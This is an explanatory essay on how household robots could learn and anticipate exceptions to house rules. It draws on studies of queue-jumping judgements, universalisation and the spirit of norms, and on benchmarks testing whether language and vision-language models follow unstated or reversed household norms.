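$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

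Suppose "leave the paintings" and "clear the table" both start with a strength of 0.5. Mira argues that the paint is wet (0.8), and Jonas argues that he needs the table at seven (0.6). Each argument supports one option and attacks the other, so leaving the paintings wins by 0.52 to 0.48. The robot then sees that the paint looks dry. If this observation has a strength of 0.7, it reduces Mira's argument to 0.54, and clearing the table narrowly wins.

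The method lets the robot explain its decision and revise it when the facts change. Civit and colleagues demonstrated it in a case study in which a caregiver and the person receiving care disagreed during a health assessment. But the outcome depends on the arguments' starting strengths. If Jonas's argument had started at 0.5, the paintings would have stayed on the table even after the paint had dried.

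The person who sets those numbers may be whoever installed the robot. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of families and their energy use, warns that smart-home systems can give the person with technical access authority over the household. That person's view becomes the default, and the others depend on them to change it. The paper argues that these systems shouldn't treat disagreement as noise, and that every family member, including children, should be able to challenge the household's arrangements. In the flat, that would mean letting both Mira and Jonas see which exceptions the robot has stored, who granted them and when they end.

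## Can a robot foresee exceptions that nobody has shown it?

A robot that learns only from permissions, demonstrations and reprimands can't learn an exception until it comes up. People can often work one out in advance because they know what the rule is for. For example, they know that readers may shout in a library if there is a fire, even if they have never seen that happen.

Mira has never told the robot why it should leave her things alone. The table lists three possible reasons and what each implies for three acts.

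| Mira's reason | Take her dirty mug to the sink | Put a letter back that has blown off her desk | Move her umbrella to another cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to find things where she left them | Yes | Yes | No |
| She wants privacy | Yes | No | Yes |
| She thinks the robot will break things | No | Yes | Yes |

Her "go ahead" for the mug makes the third reason unlikely. The other two imply different answers about the letter, so the robot can ask about the letter and use her answer to decide what to do with the umbrella too. A learner that knew only object types would have to ask about each one. But the robot has to infer her reason, and she may have several, or one that isn't on the list.

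### When people let someone jump the queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied how people make exceptions to the familiar rule "no cutting in line". They wrote 25 scenarios, with 12 in a deli, 7 in a bathroom queue and 6 at airport security. In the deli, one customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one wants a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

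The scenarios varied in how long the person would delay the queue, how much that person would gain, whether the people waiting would benefit, and how often such a situation was likely to arise. The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged the scenarios for one location, answering yes or no when asked if the person could skip the queue. Participants also rated how much better or worse off this would leave the person skipping, several people in the queue, and everyone waiting, and answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

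No simple rule explained the answers. The rule "You may go ahead if you don't want what the others are queueing for" explains the spoon case, but it predicts a clear yes or no in every scenario, and participants often disagreed. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with their answers about what would happen if everyone did it. The benefit to the person skipping the queue had no clear influence.

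These correlations don't show that people worked out the consequences first. Someone who had already decided that fetching a spoon was fine might then rate it as harmless. The order of the questions had no detectable effect on the verdicts. Awad and colleagues suspect that participants considered the consequences in either order, but the result would be the same if participants had ignored them in both.

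The researchers turned their account into a model called a SEP-net, which has three layers:

- *Scenario* variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for skipping the queue.
- *Evaluation* variables estimate the effects, such as how much worse off the last person in the queue would be.
- A *preference* variable gives the verdict, yes or no.

The verdict can depend directly on the scenario, to represent quick rule-following, or on the evaluations, to represent slower deliberation. For Mira's mug, the scenario would include the dirt and the desk, and the evaluations would include how much she would miss the mug.

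In a summary under the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compared how well two versions of the model and standard machine-learning methods predicted whether a person would say yes.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with tables of past ratings | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% | 259 ms |
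| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% | about 3 minutes |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | about 6 seconds |

The summary's abstract says that the model outperforms standard methods, but its accuracy of 0.787 only ties with XGBoost's. Dividing the problem into three layers makes the model easier to inspect, and the tie shows that it doesn't make the predictions worse. But since XGBoost predicted people's answers equally well without the layers, the result doesn't show that people think in them.

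The tie is also weak evidence about unfamiliar exceptions. In the network that Awad and colleagues drew from their data, the variable for the reason can take only the 25 values in the study, so the network can't represent a 26th reason. The accuracy figures come from training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times over. It is unclear from the summary whether the researchers ever held out a whole scenario. If they didn't, the model was trained on other people's verdicts about the same scenarios it was tested on, such as the dropped spoon. To judge a new reason, the model would need someone to estimate the effects on the people in the queue, and a robot would have to make that estimate itself.

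### What if everyone did it?

The question that best matched people's verdicts about queues has a longer history in moral philosophy, especially in Kant's work. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *universalisation*. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, define it as judging an act by what would happen if everybody felt free to do it. Their model gives the probability that someone finds an act acceptable:

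$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau\,(U(0)-U(n))+\beta}}$$

Here n is the number of people who would do it if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they did. The number τ sets how much this difference matters, and β sets a general leaning towards yes or no. Counting only the people who would want to do it avoids absurd results. For example, it would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but most people don't want to, so it isn't wrong to become one.

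Suppose the flat has a rule against leaving anything in the sink overnight, and Jonas wants to soak a burnt pan. Let τ = 1 and β = 0, and let U be 0 if nobody soaks pans. If only Jonas burns pans, U might be 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that people accept the exception. If all three flatmates would soak pans and block the sink, U might be −2, and the chance falls to 12%. The robot can make these predictions without having seen a pan in the sink.

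Levine and colleagues tested the idea with stories about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse. In both stories, a holidaymaker called John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his effect on the lake is the same. When the others weren't interested in the hook, 76% of participants said that John could use it, compared with only 44% when the others wanted it too but had decided against it.

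Participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. In a further experiment, the others were equally committed to traditional fishing in both versions, but in one version the hooks could not harm the fish, however many were used. In that version, 93% of participants accepted John's choice, compared with 51% when overfishing was possible.

Only a minority of people showed this pattern, though. When participants judged several versions with different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's choice and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would be at risk. A robot that reasoned only this way would often disagree with the people it lived with.

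Universalisation also works better for shared resources than for Mira's desk. Her rule protects one person, so whether an exception is acceptable depends mainly on what she would agree to. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking coffee grounds from a coworker's desk, which may be fine if the coworker would consent. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups universalisation with other forms of reasoning about agreement, such as virtual bargaining, in which people imagine the deal they would reach if they could discuss the matter.

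### The spirit of a norm

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that robots can't learn a norm's spirit from examples of behaviour alone. By this they mean the often unstated criteria for following the norm as circumstances change. A shopper who takes twelve giant crates through a "12 items or less" checkout obeys the sign but misses its point. The people behind may only roll their eyes, so a learner gets little feedback on such cases.

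Arnold and Scheutz argue that behaviour and sanctions are ambiguous and don't reveal the reason for a norm, so a robot that learns from them may have no basis for judging an unfamiliar case. In their example, a distracted pedestrian is in the path of a truck. A robot that has learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and has never seen anyone pushed to safety, has no incentive to push the pedestrian out of the way.

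That conclusion depends on which concepts the robot starts with. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner, which gives each norm a weight, could choose to push if its list included a norm about preventing serious injury and that norm had enough weight. But someone would have to put the norm on the list and tell the robot how to recognise when it applies. The argument is therefore strongest against learners that start with no concepts of harm, privacy or fairness.

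Arnold and Scheutz propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference and explicit reasons. In one of their examples, a manager tells a cleaning robot, "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe." The robot can then depart from its usual routine without first seeing hundreds of dangerous spills. They describe scenarios but don't test a system.

Reasons also give people a way to manipulate the robot. Arnold and Scheutz note that people often excuse a violation by claiming that it hurts nobody or serves a higher purpose. Jonas might tell the robot to open Mira's letter because it could be urgent. A robot that accepted any plausible purpose would break the rule for anyone who offered one.

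### Do language models already know the exceptions?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about why people follow rules and when they break them, so they might supply the common sense a robot lacks. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) examined language models as accounts of human moral judgement, but the models of that time are now far out of date. More recent tests measure whether models apply this knowledge while doing another task.

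In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes. The model could reach each goal by following an unstated norm or breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. Other scenes involved queues, private rooms, other people's belongings and dirty dishes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned actions for every scene, first with no hint, then with a broad category such as "traffic rules", and then with the exact rule.

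Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. The table shows how hints changed these rates. The last two columns show the share of all trials that failed for each reason.

| Hint | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached | Failed to recognise the norm | Sacrificed the goal or the norm for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
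| Category | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

In scenes with private rooms, the models followed the norm in 0.7% of trials without a hint and in 71.3% when told the rule. Even with the exact rule, they both followed the norm and achieved the goal only about half the time.

In a further test, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without a hint. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised this only to 24.5%. When a person instead described the relevant objects and their positions, without mentioning any norm, compliance rose to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached when given the exact rule. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have learned most of the norms already but failed to pick out the facts that made them relevant. The descriptions may also have helped because choosing to mention a closed bedroom door hints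 that it matters.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write such hints from the robot's camera image. Its hints named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance to 50.2%. A household robot could use a similar model to look for signs of an exception, such as dried coffee in a mug or water spreading across a desk.

NormAct tests whether models notice norms, so it is only indirect evidence about exceptions. It uses short tasks in artificial scenes, and newer models have since come out. It also treats its designers' norms as correct. One norm is to wash used dishes, which the models never did without a hint. Some households would mind if the dishes were left dirty, while others leave the washing-up until morning. In Mira's flat, a robot that applied the norm to every dirty dish could break her rule.

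### When a house rule contradicts custom

The right answer in NormAct matches custom, but under the reversed rules in *LUDIUS* it goes against custom. For a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year, for example, the original rule is to serve elders before children, and the reversed rule is to serve children first. GPT-5.6 Sol followed both versions of a rule about handing an object to an elder, using both hands or one hand as instructed.

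The only failure among the 57 reversed cases came from Gemini 4 Argon, which used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory. So none of the cases shows a model following custom instead of a stated house rule. However, the 57 cases exclude 20 of the 77 combinations of model and episode because the model hadn't passed under the original rule. The experiment also doesn't test what models do when the stated rule doesn't cover a case.

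Another group of episodes in the benchmark is closer to Mira's "go ahead". In one, a robot asks whether it should clear a cup, and the resident replies that the table will have a bit more room. To pass, the robot must recognise this as permission and clear only that cup. The best models from six developers passed about 88% of the episodes on implied meaning, which also cover sarcasm and indirect refusals, among other things. But the scoring treats the permission as covering only that cup, so it doesn't test whether a robot can tell if it may take a similar cup the next day.

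Smaller models have much more trouble setting their defaults aside. In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten vision-language models that roboticists commonly use, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw images of household scenes and chose among actions that served different values. By default, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted, which is about what random choice would achieve.

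The models often failed even when they could correctly identify the value behind an action, choosing the requested value over their default in only 16% to 29% of conflicting cases. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on similar scenes, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%.

The difference from LUDIUS may come from the size of the models, but the instructions differed too. "Serve the children first" specifies an action, while "prioritise privacy" leaves the model to work out what to do. If Mira's rule is about privacy, a robot running one of the smaller models might understand her reason and still tidy up her letters. She would do better to state both the rule about letters and the reason for it.

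### What a good guess saves, and what a bad one costs

A robot that already expects an exception can learn it much sooner. The suspicious robot that began with a 1% belief in an exception for dirty dishes needed three permissions to become 99% sure. If a language model's common sense raised that starting belief to 50%, one permission would bring it to 95%. If the exception arises in 1% of situations and the robot meets one relevant situation an evening, waiting for one sighting instead of three saves almost 11 months.

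The same common sense can be wrong about a particular household, and this is more likely when there is a house rule, because people rarely state a rule if everyone already behaves as they want. Mira may have made hers because visitors kept clearing away the dirty cups she was drawing for a still life. If so, a robot that relied on the usual assumption that nobody minds losing a dirty cup would bring back the problem her rule was meant to solve. A household robot's model could also invent exceptions, just as the models in NormGym often invented rules.

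A confident wrong guess also takes time to correct. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that Mira allows it to take dirty cups, and she says no. With the usual 5% allowance for misleading verdicts, it is still 84% sure afterwards. A second refusal lowers that to 22%. At 99%, the robot would also have taken the first cup without asking, because the earlier penalties (20 points for wrongly moving something and half a point for asking) lead it to act whenever it is more than 97.5% sure.

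One remedy is to cap any belief that comes only from custom at, say, 95%. The robot would then ask before using an exception for the first time, and custom would help it choose which questions to ask. Mira's answers and what the robot has learned from her other exceptions could raise the belief above the cap.

In an emergency, the robot may have to act on a much weaker guess. Suppose a pipe bursts above Mira's desk while she is out. The penalty for leaving her sketchbook there when she would want it moved is 100 points, and the penalty for wrongly moving it is still 20. If p is the probability that she would want it moved, the robot should move it when 100p is greater than 20(1 − p), or when p is above about 17%. A rough idea of why Mira protects her sketchbook is enough to justify moving it, even though nobody has shown the robot this exception.
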